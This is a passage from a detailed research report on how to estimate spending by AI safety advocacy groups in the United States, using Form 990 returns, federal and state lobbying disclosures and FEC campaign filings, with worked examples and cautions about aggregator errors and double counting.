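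Two other groups lobby Congress but seem to have no public tax return yet. Encode AI (2025) reported $50,000 in lobbying expenses in a filing posted that July. It was active in 2024, so it may have filed under another name, or another nonprofit may have handled its money. AI Policy Network (2025) called itself a 501(c)(4) in its lobbying registration, effective 15 April 2025. If it also started work that year, its first return would cover 2025.

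ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, would generally file a Form 990 only if it had a US nonprofit, and the total here includes nothing for it.

The Action Fund and ARI together spent $4,986,890 in 2024, up from $162,203 in 2023. The 2024 total is a minimum for the narrow scope because it excludes Encode and the Center for AI Policy. Only $968,737 of it, or 19%, went to outside lobbyists, so an estimate based on the lobbying line alone would miss most of these groups' spending.

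### Tracing the money from the funder's end

A 501(c)(4) does not have to name its donors, but a nonprofit donor must generally name the US organisations it funds. The clearest example is the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, the 501(c)(4) arm of Open Philanthropy. Siviq's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* lists its 2024 expenses as $58,649,459, a total that covers criminal justice, housing, animal welfare, global health and other causes as well as AI.

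| Use of the money | Amount | Who received it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grants abroad | $18,783,122 | Regions only |
| Grants to US organisations | $16,720,691 | Named, with purposes |
| Grant administration | $11,891,000 | Main contractor named |
| Project consulting | $8,794,283 | Largest contractors named |
| Grants to people in the US | $1,855,683 | Not named |
| Taxes, legal fees and other costs | $604,680 | Mostly not named |

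The grant schedule lists 29 grants to US organisations. Seven are for AI work, judging by the stated purpose or the recipient's mission.

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | General support | $2,948,728 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | General support | $400,000 |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | Cybersecurity bootcamp | $180,000 |
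| Players Philanthropy Fund | AI policy research on the EU and Latin America | $110,000 |
| Future Tech Insights | Public understanding of AI safety | $100,000 |
| Ashgro | AI safety community-building | $31,495 |
| Virtue AI | Prizes at a 2024 research competition | $30,000 |
| Total | | $3,800,223 |

The total leaves out four other grants on the schedule: two for the UK Day One Project, one for student forecasting competitions and one for organising at MIT. Some of that work might involve AI, and including all four would raise the total to $4.1 million.

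Much less of the money went to advocacy in the United States. The money for ARI clearly counts as advocacy, and the Future Tech Insights grant probably does too, as public education. Together they total about $3.05 million. The rest went mostly to research, training and work on other countries' policies.

The fund may have spent more on AI than the schedule shows. $14.8 million of its foreign grants went to Europe, and some could have gone to AI groups there, though these would matter little for an estimate of American advocacy. The $8.8 million it spent on project consulting is a bigger gap. The fund paid 14 contractors more than $100,000 each but had to name only the five highest-paid, so the return would not identify an AI policy consultant who was paid less than those five.

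The fund also reported $1.2 million of political spending. Schedule C describes it as grants for work that included helping to elect officials who shared the fund's policy positions. The schedule doesn't name the recipients or the policies, so there is no basis for counting any of this money as AI spending. The fund owed $251,979 in tax on it because a 501(c)(4) with investment income pays tax on election spending. That is 21% of $1.2 million after a $100 deduction, so the tax is consistent with the reported spending.

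The fund's only contribution that year was a gift of publicly traded stock worth $79.3 million. The return omits the donor's name, but the stock probably came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who are among the fund's directors. The couple's fortune supports most of Open Philanthropy's work.

Open Philanthropy listed the ARI grant in its public database as $3 million over two years, under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". The amount on the tax return is $51,272 lower. The fund probably recorded the whole grant in 2024 and discounted the later payment slightly to its present value, which is normal under accrual accounting.

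This grant, which is listed in a grant database, made up about 56% of ARI's contributions for 2024. The other $2.3 million came from donors not named in its tax return.

### How $16.8 million became one group's income

Most people look up a nonprofit on an aggregator, a site that turns IRS data into profiles, instead of reading the raw returns. These profiles often contain mistakes.

The most common figure for the Open Philanthropy Action Fund's 2024 grants is $16.8 million. Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* gives that total for 29 grants, which matches the grant schedule, where the 29 entries add up to $16,815,139. But the total covers every cause, and AI grants make up 23% of it. The largest grant, $6.4 million, went to the Accountable Justice Action Fund, and another $2.5 million went to the Plant Based Foods Association.

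Impala, another aggregator, attributes the entire $16.8 million to ARI. Its summary describes the Action Fund as a major funder "which contributes $16.8M", a substantial portion of ARI's revenue, but lists that revenue as $501,700. The page also shows only one grant to ARI, for $2.9 million. The software most likely used the funder's total instead of the size of a single grant. Adding the $16.8 million to the $5 million of spending found above would more than quadruple the 2024 figure.

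Grant dates can also mislead. Kindora lists the same 29 grants but labels them 2025, and it cites a form that only private foundations file. It labels an earlier set, presumably from the 2023 return, as 2024. A researcher who trusted these labels would date the ARI grant a year late.

With its year corrected, the earlier list includes about $1.4 million in AI grants: $404,546 for the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, $400,000 for the Federation of American Scientists' work on AI policy, $341,660 for AI policy at IFP Action and $230,000 for safety research at Leap Laboratories. The fund's AI grants therefore seem to have more than doubled in 2024 while its total expenses fell from $77.5 million to $58.6 million, so its overall budget is a poor guide to its spending on AI.

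Other profiles have simpler faults:

- Impala spreads the $16.8 million across 82 grantees, although the schedule has 29 entries.
- Lucido Data's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Ltd* gives ARI's expenses as $0 in both 2023 and 2024.
- Cause IQ's *Americans for Responsible Innovation* stops at the 2023 return, so the group appears to have spent $23,064 a year.
- Siviq's readable table for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund omits three small expense entries worth $33,949, though its copy of the raw data includes them.

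Simple arithmetic catches most of these errors. A group can't receive more from one donor than its total revenue, its expense lines should add up to the total, and a lobbying group with paid staff must have some expenses. Comparing the donor's and recipient's records of a grant also helps. Cause IQ lists IFP Action's revenue as $1,541,660, the sum of two grants on Kindora's list, so the Open Philanthropy Action Fund seems to have supplied all of it. When two profiles disagree, readers can resolve the difference using the IRS's own files, and ProPublica explains where to get them.

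### When the returns arrive

The groups here use the full six-month extension, which moves their deadline from May to 15 November. Advocacy Action Fund (2025), another 501(c)(4), signed its 2024 return on 13 November 2025. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund and the Center for Responsible Innovation signed theirs on 16 November, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund signed on 17 November, the last possible day because the 15th fell on a Saturday.

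Some returns come even later. ARI's 2023 return is dated 10 April 2025, almost five months after the extended deadline. Cause IQ posted the figures on 6 June, so the public waited more than 17 months after the end of 2023 to learn that the group had spent $23,064.

Returns for 2025 were due by 16 November 2026 with an extension. In early December 2026, the IRS may have many returns that aggregators have not yet posted, and a researcher can get them sooner by asking the groups for copies. The same extension would give Public First Action until 15 November 2027 to file for 2026, so its full expenses for the midterm year may stay unknown until a year after the election.

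## Counting federal lobbying

Lobbying reports reach the public much sooner than tax returns. Filers have 20 days after the end of each quarter and can't get an extension, so reports for July to September 2026 were due on 20 October. But each report contains only one dollar figure, and filers don't all include the same things in it.

### Who has to report

Federal law requires reports from people who are paid to lobby Congress or senior executive branch officials. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying, including preparation, over any three-month period. A lobbying contact can be a meeting, call or email with a member of Congress or an aide.

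An organisation that employs a lobbyist must register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. An outside firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying. In January 2025, these thresholds rose from $14,000 and $3,000, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025).

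The 20% test probably leaves more spending unreported than the dollar thresholds do. If ten researchers at a think tank each spend 15% of their time lobbying congressional staff, together they do the work of one and a half full-time lobbyists, but none meets the definition, so the think tank doesn't have to register. Once an organisation registers, it must count the lobbying time of all its employees, including those below 20%.

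### What the dollar figure includes

An organisation with its own lobbyists reports its expenses, which include part of its salaries and overhead and everything it pays outside firms for lobbying. An outside firm reports its income from each client. Both make a good-faith estimate and round it to the nearest $10,000. For amounts under $5,000, they tick a box and give no figure. Rounding barely changes a large organisation's total, but a firm that earns $5,700 from a client reports $10,000, which is 75% too high.

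The rules leave room for judgement. An organisation may ask staff what share of their time they spend on lobbying, or it may report the whole budget of its Washington office, so two groups doing identical work could report different amounts.

The choice of accounting method can make a much larger difference. Organisations reporting expenses use one of three:

| Method | Who may use it | Lobbying of state and local officials | Appeals to the public |
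|---|---|---|---|
| A: lobbying law definitions | Any organisation | Left out | Left out |
| B: tax code section 6033(b)(8) | Charities that report lobbying to the IRS under that section | Included | Included |
| C: tax code section 162(e) | Companies, trade associations and some other tax-exempt groups | Included | Included |

Suppose two groups each spend $200,000 lobbying Congress, $100,000 lobbying state legislators and $300,000 on ads asking voters to call their senators. The group using method A reports $200,000, while the group using B or C reports $600,000. Groups using B or C can't subtract the state work or the ads. They also have to use the same method for the whole calendar year, so a change in January may come from a new method rather than new spending.

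Method A includes some work connected to state campaigns. In one example from the U.S. House of Representatives, a company that wants a road built hires one firm to help write its lobbying plan and another to place local ads. The company reports the cost of the plan, because its federal lobbyists will use it, but not the cost of placing the ads.

ARI and Encode both used method A in the filings counted here, so their figures are comparable with each other. These figures would exclude ads like those ARI ran in Massachusetts and any lobbying Encode does on state bills.

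Lobbying reports do not divide spending by issue. Encode AI reported $50,000 for the second quarter of 2025, which covered work on AI provisions in the annual defence bill, the fight over preemption, and the Take It Down Act, which concerns sexual imagery posted online without consent. Only some of this work has much to do with catastrophic risk, and the filing does not show how much of the money went to it.

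The list of bills can also be out of date. Allegiance Strategies lobbies for the American Security Fund, which describes itself as a nonprofit advocating for AI safety and biosecurity. The firm's report for the third quarter of 2025 lists many bills from 2023 that had expired when the previous Congress ended (U.S. Senate, 2025). Its *Lobbying Report* for the first quarter of 2026 still lists several of them (U.S. Senate, 2026). A long list of bills is therefore weak evidence of how much lobbying a firm did.

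### Two ways to count the same money twice

ARI reported $230,000 of expenses for the third quarter of 2024 in a filing published by the U.S. Senate (2024). The filing lists two lobbyists on ARI's staff. ARI also hired outside firms, which file separately. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* covers one of those relationships. A researcher who finds both sets of filings may mistakenly add them together.

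The $230,000 ARI reported should already include what it paid outside lobbying firms, so adding the firms' fees would count that money twice. ARI's tax return shows $467,500 in fees to outside lobbyists for 2024, or about $117,000 a quarter if it spread them evenly. Adding that to the $230,000 would give $347,000, an overstatement of about 51%.

Only the client's own report should count if it files one; otherwise, the lobbying firms' income is the only federal record. ControlAI did not file its own report in early 2024, but Chamber Hill Strategies, which began working for the group on 12 February, reported $20,000 of income from it and listed work on several deepfake bills (U.S. Senate, 2024). Firms' reports can also overlap if one firm hires another, since both may report income from the same work.

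ControlAI now has a US nonprofit, Control AI US, Inc., with its own lobbying registration. The nonprofit has also been the client of a separately registered lobbyist since March 2026, so anyone adding up its 2026 spending will have to avoid the same error.

Repeated reports can also inflate the total. Legis1, a site that turns lobbying filings into short articles, found two reports for the Open Philanthropy Action Fund for the second quarter of 2026. Kyle House Group filed both, and each showed $110,000 and named the same four lobbyists. A firm must file one report per client per quarter. The second is therefore probably an amendment or an accidental repeat, which makes $110,000 a safer figure than $220,000.

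None of that $110,000 should be counted in an AI total without better evidence. According to Legis1, neither report names an issue, and the fund works on many causes besides AI.

The U.S. Senate's database labels amended reports with codes, such as "4A" for an amended fourth-quarter report. An amendment restates the quarter's spending, so a researcher should keep only the latest version.

### Why aggregator totals are only leads

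Legis1's figures for the Center for AI Policy show that lobbying totals can conflict even within one source. One article puts the group's spending at $531,720 over eight filings since 2024, while another puts it at $483,720 over nine filings since December 2023. The second total should not be smaller, because it covers more filings over a longer period.

Both totals appear in the second article's breakdown of filings by lobbyist. The eight filings that name Katherine Forscey total $531,720, and the nine that name Jason Green-Lowe total $483,720. Legis1 seems to have used one lobbyist's filings as the organisation's total in each article. The number of filings is also suspicious, because there were only six quarters between January 2024 and June 2025. Eight filings must therefore include something other than quarterly reports, such as a registration or an amendment.

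The quarterly amounts are more useful. They were $77,591 for the first quarter of 2025 and $74,165 for the second, or $151,756 together. The $531,720 may or may not include the second quarter. Depending on which of the two totals is used and which 2025 amounts are subtracted, about $330,000 to $450,000 is left for 2024, possibly including a little from late 2023.

ARI's total is harder to interpret. Legis1 reports that ARI has spent $2.81 million since April 2024 and lists $980,000 for three outside firms: $600,000 for Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, $240,000 for Mindset Advocacy and $140,000 for Navigators Global. If the $2.81 million counts those fees twice, the correct total is $1.83 million.

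ARI's tax return shows that it paid Navigators $240,000 in 2024 alone, well above Legis1's total for the whole engagement. Legis1 may have missed some filings, or part of the firm's work may have fallen outside the federal definition of lobbying.

If ARI spent at the rate in its third-quarter report, it spent about $690,000 from April to December 2024. Subtracting that from Legis1's total leaves $1.14 million to $2.12 million for 2025, or somewhat less if the total also covers the first quarter of 2026. A reasonable range for 2025 is $0.9 million to $2.1 million. The lower half looks more likely, because ARI would have had to more than double its quarterly spending to reach the top. But ARI was growing, so the top is possible.

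### Yearly totals by group

The table combines these figures, assuming that a group with only one known quarterly amount kept spending at that rate while it was registered. For the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the table uses the $501,237 in lobbying fees from the 2024 tax return instead of the quarterly reports, and applies the same rate to later years.

| Group | 2024 | 2025 | January–September 2026 |
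|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | $690,000 | $0.9–2.1 million | $0.7–1.6 million |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $500,000 | $500,000 | $375,000 |
| Center for AI Policy | $330,000–450,000 | $150,000 | Closed |
| Encode | Not registered | $170,000 | $150,000 |
| American Security Fund | $120,000 | $120,000 | $90,000 |
| ControlAI | $20,000–80,000 | Not estimated | Not estimated |
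| Total | $1.7–1.8 million | $1.8–3.0 million | $1.3–2.2 million |

Only four amounts behind this table come directly from filings: $230,000 for ARI, $50,000 for Encode, $30,000 for the American Security Fund and $20,000 for ControlAI. The 2024 range looks narrow mainly because ARI and the Action Fund each have a single estimate, so the real uncertainty is greater. Every 2026 figure assumes spending continued at an earlier rate. ARI hired another firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies, in January 2026, so its spending may have risen.

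The later totals also leave out several groups, including the AI Policy Network, ControlAI's US nonprofit, and the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit that educates the public about advanced AI. The Alliance named three lobbyists in its U.S. Senate *Lobbying Report* (2026), which its chief executive signed in January. If each of these three groups spent $50,000 a quarter, as Encode did, they would add $450,000 to the first nine months of 2026.

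Searching the filings by subject can find spending that a search for familiar names would miss. For instance, a *Lobbying Report* (2026) that Jeffrey H. Starr signed in April lists six lobbyists, including former congressman Chris Stewart. Their issues included "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence" and federal funding for research on AI alignment and control. Researchers can use the registrant's Senate ID, 401109519, to follow its filings from quarter to quarter.

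The totals would probably remain small by industry standards even with such groups added. Google spent $3.57 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

### Using lobbying to estimate a whole budget

Some groups have lobbying reports but no tax return yet. If lobbying usually took up a steady share of a group's budget, a researcher could estimate the total budget by dividing the reported lobbying spending by that share. Only the Action Fund and ARI have enough data here to try this.

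The Action Fund's lobbying fees were 21% of its expenses in 2024, according to its return on Siviq. The amount in its quarterly reports should be higher if the outside firms lobbied Congress, because the reports must also include staff time. Adding all of the fund's staff costs would bring the share to 45%. Legal fees could also count if lawyers drafted bills or memos for lobbying meetings, and the share could then reach 64%. But a method A report would exclude any fees for work on SB 1047 in Sacramento, so the share could fall below 21%.

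ARI's 2024 expenses, also listed on Siviq, averaged about $648,000 a quarter. The $230,000 in lobbying it reported for the third quarter equals 35% of that average. The estimated $690,000 in lobbying for the full year equals 27% of annual expenses, a lower share partly because ARI registered only in March.

These figures suggest a working range of 21% to 45% for lobbying as a share of budget. The Center for AI Policy reported an estimated $330,000 to $450,000 of lobbying in 2024, which implies a budget of $0.7 million to $2.1 million. The Action Fund and ARI together spent $5.0 million that year, so adding the Center for AI Policy would raise the total by 15% to 43%. Encode's $170,000 of lobbying in 2025 implies a budget of about $380,000 to $810,000.

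The true budgets could easily fall outside these ranges. Two groups in a single year are too few to show how much the share varies across the field, and one of the two shares depends on a substitute for the lobbying reports. Both groups relied heavily on outside firms, while the Center for AI Policy did all its lobbying with its own staff. Three of its staff were registered lobbyists, so lobbying may have taken an unusually large share of its payroll. That would put its budget towards the lower end of the range.

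The share also changes with a group's strategy. A group that adds a large ad campaign will spend more without reporting more under method A, so a 2024 ratio would understate its 2026 budget. The method works even less well for a group that campaigns mainly in the states, since federal lobbying might be a tiny part of its work. It is also unsuitable for the American Security Fund, because the $30,000 is one firm's income and leaves out any lobbying by the fund's own staff.

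For a small Washington group that mostly lobbies Congress, using the ratio is still better than counting its budget as zero or counting only its lobbying. The 2025 returns for ARI and the Action Fund would add a second year of data and show whether the share is stable even within one group.

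## Counting money spent in the states

The federal lobbying reports that ARI and Encode file do not cover their state-level work. This is a large omission because states have passed frontier AI laws and Congress has not. Researchers have to search one state at a time to find this spending.

### Fifty registries

All 50 states require lobbyists to register, but only 24 also require registration by the clients who pay them, according to Ballotpedia's *Lobbyist registration guidelines*. In the other 26, a researcher may have to find a client through its lobbyists. The office that keeps the records also varies by state. California's are with the secretary of state, Nebraska's with the clerk of the legislature and Virginia's with an ethics council.

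The dollar figures vary even more. In Texas, the most useful figure is what a client expects to pay, which the state's data give as a range, according to Transparency USA's *Lobbying*. Lobbyists' employers in Washington State report once a year, according to the Washington Public Disclosure Commission. Some records show no amount. The Virginia Public Access Project's *The Alliance for Secure AI Action* names the Alliance's policy director, who registered as a lobbyist on 11 December 2025, but gives no spending. When the Sunlight Foundation's *How transparent is your state's lobbying disclosure?* (2015) compared the rules, 33 states did not require lobbyists to itemise all their expenses.

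States also differ in how they treat staff time. State and Federal Communications (2012), a compliance firm, counted 27 states that required some reporting on employees who lobby without being registered lobbyists. California included such an employee's pay only if they spent at least 10% of their paid time in a month on lobbying. The federal rules have no such cut-off once an organisation registers, so an organisation could report less for the same team's work under California's rules than under the federal ones.

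If a group has a tax return for the year, state filings show where its money went but don't change the total, because Form 990 covers its spending in every state. State filings add to an estimate when a group has no return for the year, and no group has one yet for 2026.

### California's two bills

Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. The Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53, according to a California Assembly analysis.

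This count doesn't include the totals these four sponsors reported to Cal-Access, the state's lobbying database, but other records set some limits on them. The Action Fund's outside lobbying in Sacramento can't have cost more than the $500,000 or so it paid all its outside lobbyists in 2024. Any part of that sum that went to Sacramento should be subtracted from the federal estimate. The Secure AI Project spent almost nothing in 2024.

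Economic Security isn't an AI safety group, so only its spending on AI counts toward the broad scope. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported SB 1047, credits the group with the idea for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that became part of the bill.

More figures are available for the companies. Most of the figures below come from CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), and Google's 2024 figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024).

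| Organisation | Position | California lobbying, 2024 | California lobbying, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four sponsors | Sponsored one or both bills | Missing | Missing |
| TechEquity | Its sister group backed SB 53 | Missing | Nearly $200,000 |
| Anthropic | Backed SB 53 | None reported | More than $200,000 |
| Google | Opposed SB 1047 | $10.7 million in July–September alone | More than $3.5 million |
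| Meta | Opposed SB 1047 | Less than in 2025 | At least $4.6 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed SB 1047 | Less than in 2025 | $300,000 |
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047 | Nearly $140,000 | More than $155,000 |

These amounts cover everything each organisation lobbied on, because employers in California report one lobbying total per quarter and don't have to divide it by bill (CalMatters, 2024). Andreessen Horowitz, for example, also has large investments in cryptocurrency, so its total may include lobbying on that.

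Google spent $10.7 million lobbying California officials in the summer of 2024. LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* reported that this was nearly 90 times what the company spent in the same months of 2023, which puts the earlier figure at about $120,000. Almost all of the $10.7 million therefore went on that summer's legislative fights. But Google was fighting both SB 1047 and a bill that would have made tech platforms pay news outlets, and its filings don't separate the two campaigns. If a tenth of the money went against SB 1047, that would still be more than twice what the Action Fund paid its outside lobbyists all year.

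Trade groups also spent money on the industry side. The Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 1047, and TechNet each reported nearly $200,000 of California lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the lobbying frenzy over California's AI companion bills*. Two smaller groups reported a combined $100,000. All four were working on chatbot bills and many others, so their figures also don't show how much was spent on SB 53.

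Counting the organisations on each side of a bill gives a rough idea of support and opposition, but not of spending. Pluribus News reported that opponents of SB 1047 outnumbered supporters by more than 3 to 1 in a Senate tally. Some of the organisations counted may have spent only the cost of a letter.

Only TechEquity's money in the table could count as AI safety spending, and it belongs in the broad scope. It could add at most $200,000, because the group also works on other technology issues. The rule for AI companies excludes Anthropic's lobbying.

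Anyone looking up the sponsors' missing totals should watch for a few problems in Cal-Access:

- Filings cite a bill by number without the year, so a search for SB 53 can return lobbying on an older SB 53. The California Target Book, which matches filings to bills, warns its users about this.
- Old bills stay on the lists. A TechEquity coalition report for January to March 2025 still includes SB 1047, months after the veto.
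- Organisations have no common identifier. CalMatters' *Computer And Communications Industry Association* links four versions of that group's name by hand. Encode appears as "Encode Justice" in California bill analyses and "Encode AI" in federal filings, so both names need a search.
- Lobbying firms and their clients file separately. Capitol Weekly's *Second quarter spending on lobbying firms tops $89 million* adds up only the firms' reports, on Form 625, so its totals miss lobbying by a client's own staff.

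California also publishes records of "behested payments", which are donations to nonprofits made at an official's request. Meta made 34 of them in 2025, totaling $1,245,000, according to CalMatters. Google gave $10,000 at the request of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. A similar payment by an AI safety donor would appear in these records and not in the lobbying totals.

### New York's RAISE Act

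This count includes no New York lobbying filings on the RAISE Act from either side. The state's Commission on Ethics and Lobbying in Government holds those records, so a fuller count would start there.

Some groups certainly spent money on the bill. Encode says its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, leads its state policy work, including on the RAISE Act and SB 53. His salary is a cost of both campaigns, but a search for outside lobbying contracts would miss it.

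AI super PACs spent nearly $19 million in support of Alex Bores, the act's sponsor, but that figure can't substitute for a count of state spending. The money went to a race for Congress after the act had passed, and it appears in FEC data.

Illinois has the same gap. Encode campaigned there for a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in 2026, but its account of the campaign doesn't include costs. In Massachusetts, Encode and ARI joined a petition urging Representative Lori Trahan not to co-sponsor federal preemption, which gathered more than 3,800 signatures. The petition's cost probably wouldn't appear in state lobbying totals, because it concerned a federal bill, or in the groups' federal totals, which exclude appeals to the public.

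### Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee

In early January 2026, Encode and the Secure AI Project hired the same law firm, Radcliffe, Gilbertson & Brady, within days of each other to lobby in Nebraska. By mid-March they had spent nearly $50,000 between them, not counting staff time, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026).

A Republican state senator, Tanya Storer, introduced a bill on 15 January that would have required safety plans from AI companies. The legislature postponed it indefinitely on 17 April, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026).

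The Examiner, a conservative outlet, found that both groups also registered lobbyists in two other Republican states, Utah and Tennessee, before Republican legislators there introduced similar bills. In Tennessee, the groups again appeared to share a law firm, and they run a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety. Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, the representative who introduced the Utah bill. It also paid for a poll and used the results in mass text messages to voters.

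The Examiner presents this as a coordinated campaign by outsiders with ties to the Left. It points out that the groups are based in Washington and San Francisco, that several Encode employees have worked for Democrats or left-of-centre groups, and that Encode's founder said in 2023 that most of its money came from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, a liberal billionaire. The Secure AI Project doesn't disclose its donors. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, is a major Democratic donor.

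Adam Billen, Encode's co-executive director, replied that the group is nonpartisan and works with policymakers in both parties. A spokesman for the Secure AI Project said the project also supports legislators of both parties, and that public support for AI safeguards probably explains much of the "inbound interest" it gets from elected officials.

The evidence for coordination is strong, and neither reply disputes it. The two groups had already publicly co-sponsored SB 53. The evidence that they pushed an unwanted bill on Nebraska is much weaker. The Nebraska Legislature (2026) recorded testimony in favour from the state attorney general's office as well as from the Secure AI Project, and the committee advanced the bill by seven votes to none. Hiring lobbyists days before a bill appears suggests that the groups knew it was coming and perhaps helped to write it, but it doesn't show who approached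 whom.

The $50,000 counts in the narrow scope either way. Multiplying it by four wouldn't give a reliable yearly figure, because the groups had less reason to keep paying after the bill died in April.

Nebraska's records are unusually good. Under the statute published by Counsel Stack, a lobbyist's registration must state the lobbyist's pay, and both client and lobbyist then report every quarter. Even these records need care. In the Nebraska Legislature's *Quarterly Reports of Principals and Lobbyists* for 2024, ACT, the testing company, reported paying its lobbying firm $45,000, while the firm reported receiving $40,000. Accel Entertainment, a gambling company, entered one of its four payments of $12,750 as a reimbursement, so adding up only the compensation column gives $38,250 instead of $51,000. As with federal reports, a total should include only one side's record of each fee.

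### Estimating a state with no usable figure

Where a registry shows who lobbied but not what they earned, a researcher can still make a rough estimate:

1. List the group's registered lobbyists in the state, and separate outside hires from its own staff.
2. Count contracts instead of people, since a firm may register several lobbyists for one fee.
3. Multiply the number of contracts by a low and a high price from a state that discloses fees, for the same length of time.
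4. Leave out staff, whose pay belongs in the group's general budget.
5. Mark the result as inferred, and replace it as soon as a filing turns up.

The Secure AI Project's work in Utah is a good test case for counting state spending. According to the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*, the group hired two men to lobby on the bill: Greg Curtis, a former speaker of the Utah House, and a local official. Two of its own staff also registered. That makes two outside contracts, unless the two men shared one.

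The low price is $10,000, the median fee of four ordinary clients in Nebraska's 2024 register. These were the first four in its alphabetical list that paid a lobbying firm between January and March, during the legislative session, and they paid $2,500, $10,000, $10,000 and $12,750. The high price is $25,000, half of the $50,000 that Encode and the Secure AI Project together spent in Nebraska. Two contracts therefore come to between $20,000 and $50,000 for the quarter.

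The upper half of that range looks more likely because the high price comes from the same group, working on the same kind of bill in the same months, and a former speaker may charge more than an ordinary lobbyist. Four contracts from one state are a very small sample. If the group kept both men on for a full year, the cost would be four times as high.

The same prices give a rough total for both groups in all three states. The table is based on the assumption that Encode had one outside contract in Utah and each group had one in Tennessee.

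| State | Group | Outside contracts | January–March 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | Both | One each | $50,000 | State records, to mid-March |
| Utah | Secure AI Project | Two | $20,000–50,000 | Inferred |
| Utah | Encode | One | $10,000–25,000 | Inferred |
| Tennessee | Both | One each | $20,000–50,000 | Inferred |
| Total | | | $100,000–175,000 | Half or more inferred |

If Encode paid half of the Nebraska lobbying bill, its share would be $45,000 to $75,000. Its federal lobbying cost about $50,000 a quarter when it reported in 2025, so an estimate based only on federal reports could miss half of Encode's lobbying spending for that quarter. The table also leaves out the polls, the text messages and the Tennessee campaign, which may have cost more than the lobbyists.

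### Money for state candidates

Candidates for governor and state legislature report to state election offices. The FEC's data generally leave out money spent on their races, even when a national group spends it.

Gifts to these candidates are the easiest spending to find. Encode gave $10,000 directly to Fiefia's campaign, which has to disclose it. Federal law bars corporations, including incorporated nonprofits, from giving to candidates for Congress, but Utah lets them give to state candidates. A researcher who knows only the federal rules might not think to look for such a gift.

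Advertisements are harder to attribute because the candidate an ad supports doesn't show which side paid for it. Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, cites a Politico report that Public First ran ads for Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running for governor of Florida. The ads praised his apparent opposition to federal preemption. Leading the Future, which wants preemption, had pledged $5 million to support him.

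This count includes no cost figure for Public First's ads and no Florida filing for them, and such a filing may not exist. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, describes how both networks support state candidates through "issue ads" from their 501(c)(4)s. These ads praise a candidate's position without asking for a vote, and they don't appear in state PAC filings.

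In Tennessee, Public First ran an ad of this kind for Marsha Blackburn, a US senator running for governor. The tracker lists it as a six-figure purchase, so it cost between $100,000 and $999,999. That range belongs in the middle scope for 2026, marked as inferred. Files kept by the Federal Communications Commission might narrow the range, because television stations must post the prices of some ads on national legislative issues there.

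Totals for all state races are of little use for measuring the safety side's spending. Jenkins cites a Tech Oversight Project figure of more than $20 million in AI money by August 2026, most of it from Meta and Google. The tracker had found only $1.9 million from Meta by 22 June. The figures probably differ in part because the tracker uses state filings from only Texas and Illinois. It also lists Meta's $20 million California committee as dormant, so a total that counted money given to committees would be far higher than one that counted only money the committees had spent.

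## Counting election spending from federal campaign filings

Spending on congressional races is better documented than spending on state races. But a super PAC discloses large ad purchases weeks or months before it discloses its donors, so a careless reader may compare October's spending with June's receipts.

### What the FEC receives, and when

Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic arm of the Public First network, bought its first ads for Brian Poindexter, a House candidate in Ohio, in April 2026. Its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on 24 April, lists $18,000 for production and $57,720 for online placement, both dated 22 April. The report names the firm that handled the ads, Bryson Gillette, and gives a running total for the race, but doesn't list donors.

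Donors appear on Form 3X, the periodic report. Its Schedule A lists receipts, Schedule B lists most payments and Schedule E lists independent expenditures, while a summary page gives cash and debts. A super PAC that files quarterly and spent money on New York's June primary and the general election had these deadlines:

| Report | Period it covers | Due |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | January to March 2026 | 15 April |
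| Pre-primary (New York) | 1 April to 3 June | 11 June |
| Second quarter | 4 to 30 June | 15 July |
| Third quarter | July to September | 15 October |
| Pre-general | 1 to 14 October | 22 October |
| Post-general | 15 October to 23 November | 3 December |
| Year-end | 24 November to 31 December | 31 January 2027 |

Some committees miss these deadlines. Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Alleges Pop-Up PAC Targeting Colorado Primary Violated Federal Reporting Rules* (2026) describes a super PAC that spent $350,000 attacking a Democrat in a House primary. According to the complaint, the PAC never filed the report due 12 days before the vote, so voters couldn't see who had paid for the ads.

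The payee's name can also be uninformative. Two of Leading the Future's super PACs sent more than 90% of their spending, over $10 million, to two Delaware companies whose addresses are mail centres, according to a complaint covered in Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). This makes it harder to learn who produced the ads, but it doesn't change the spending totals.

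### How a committee can seem to spend more than it raised

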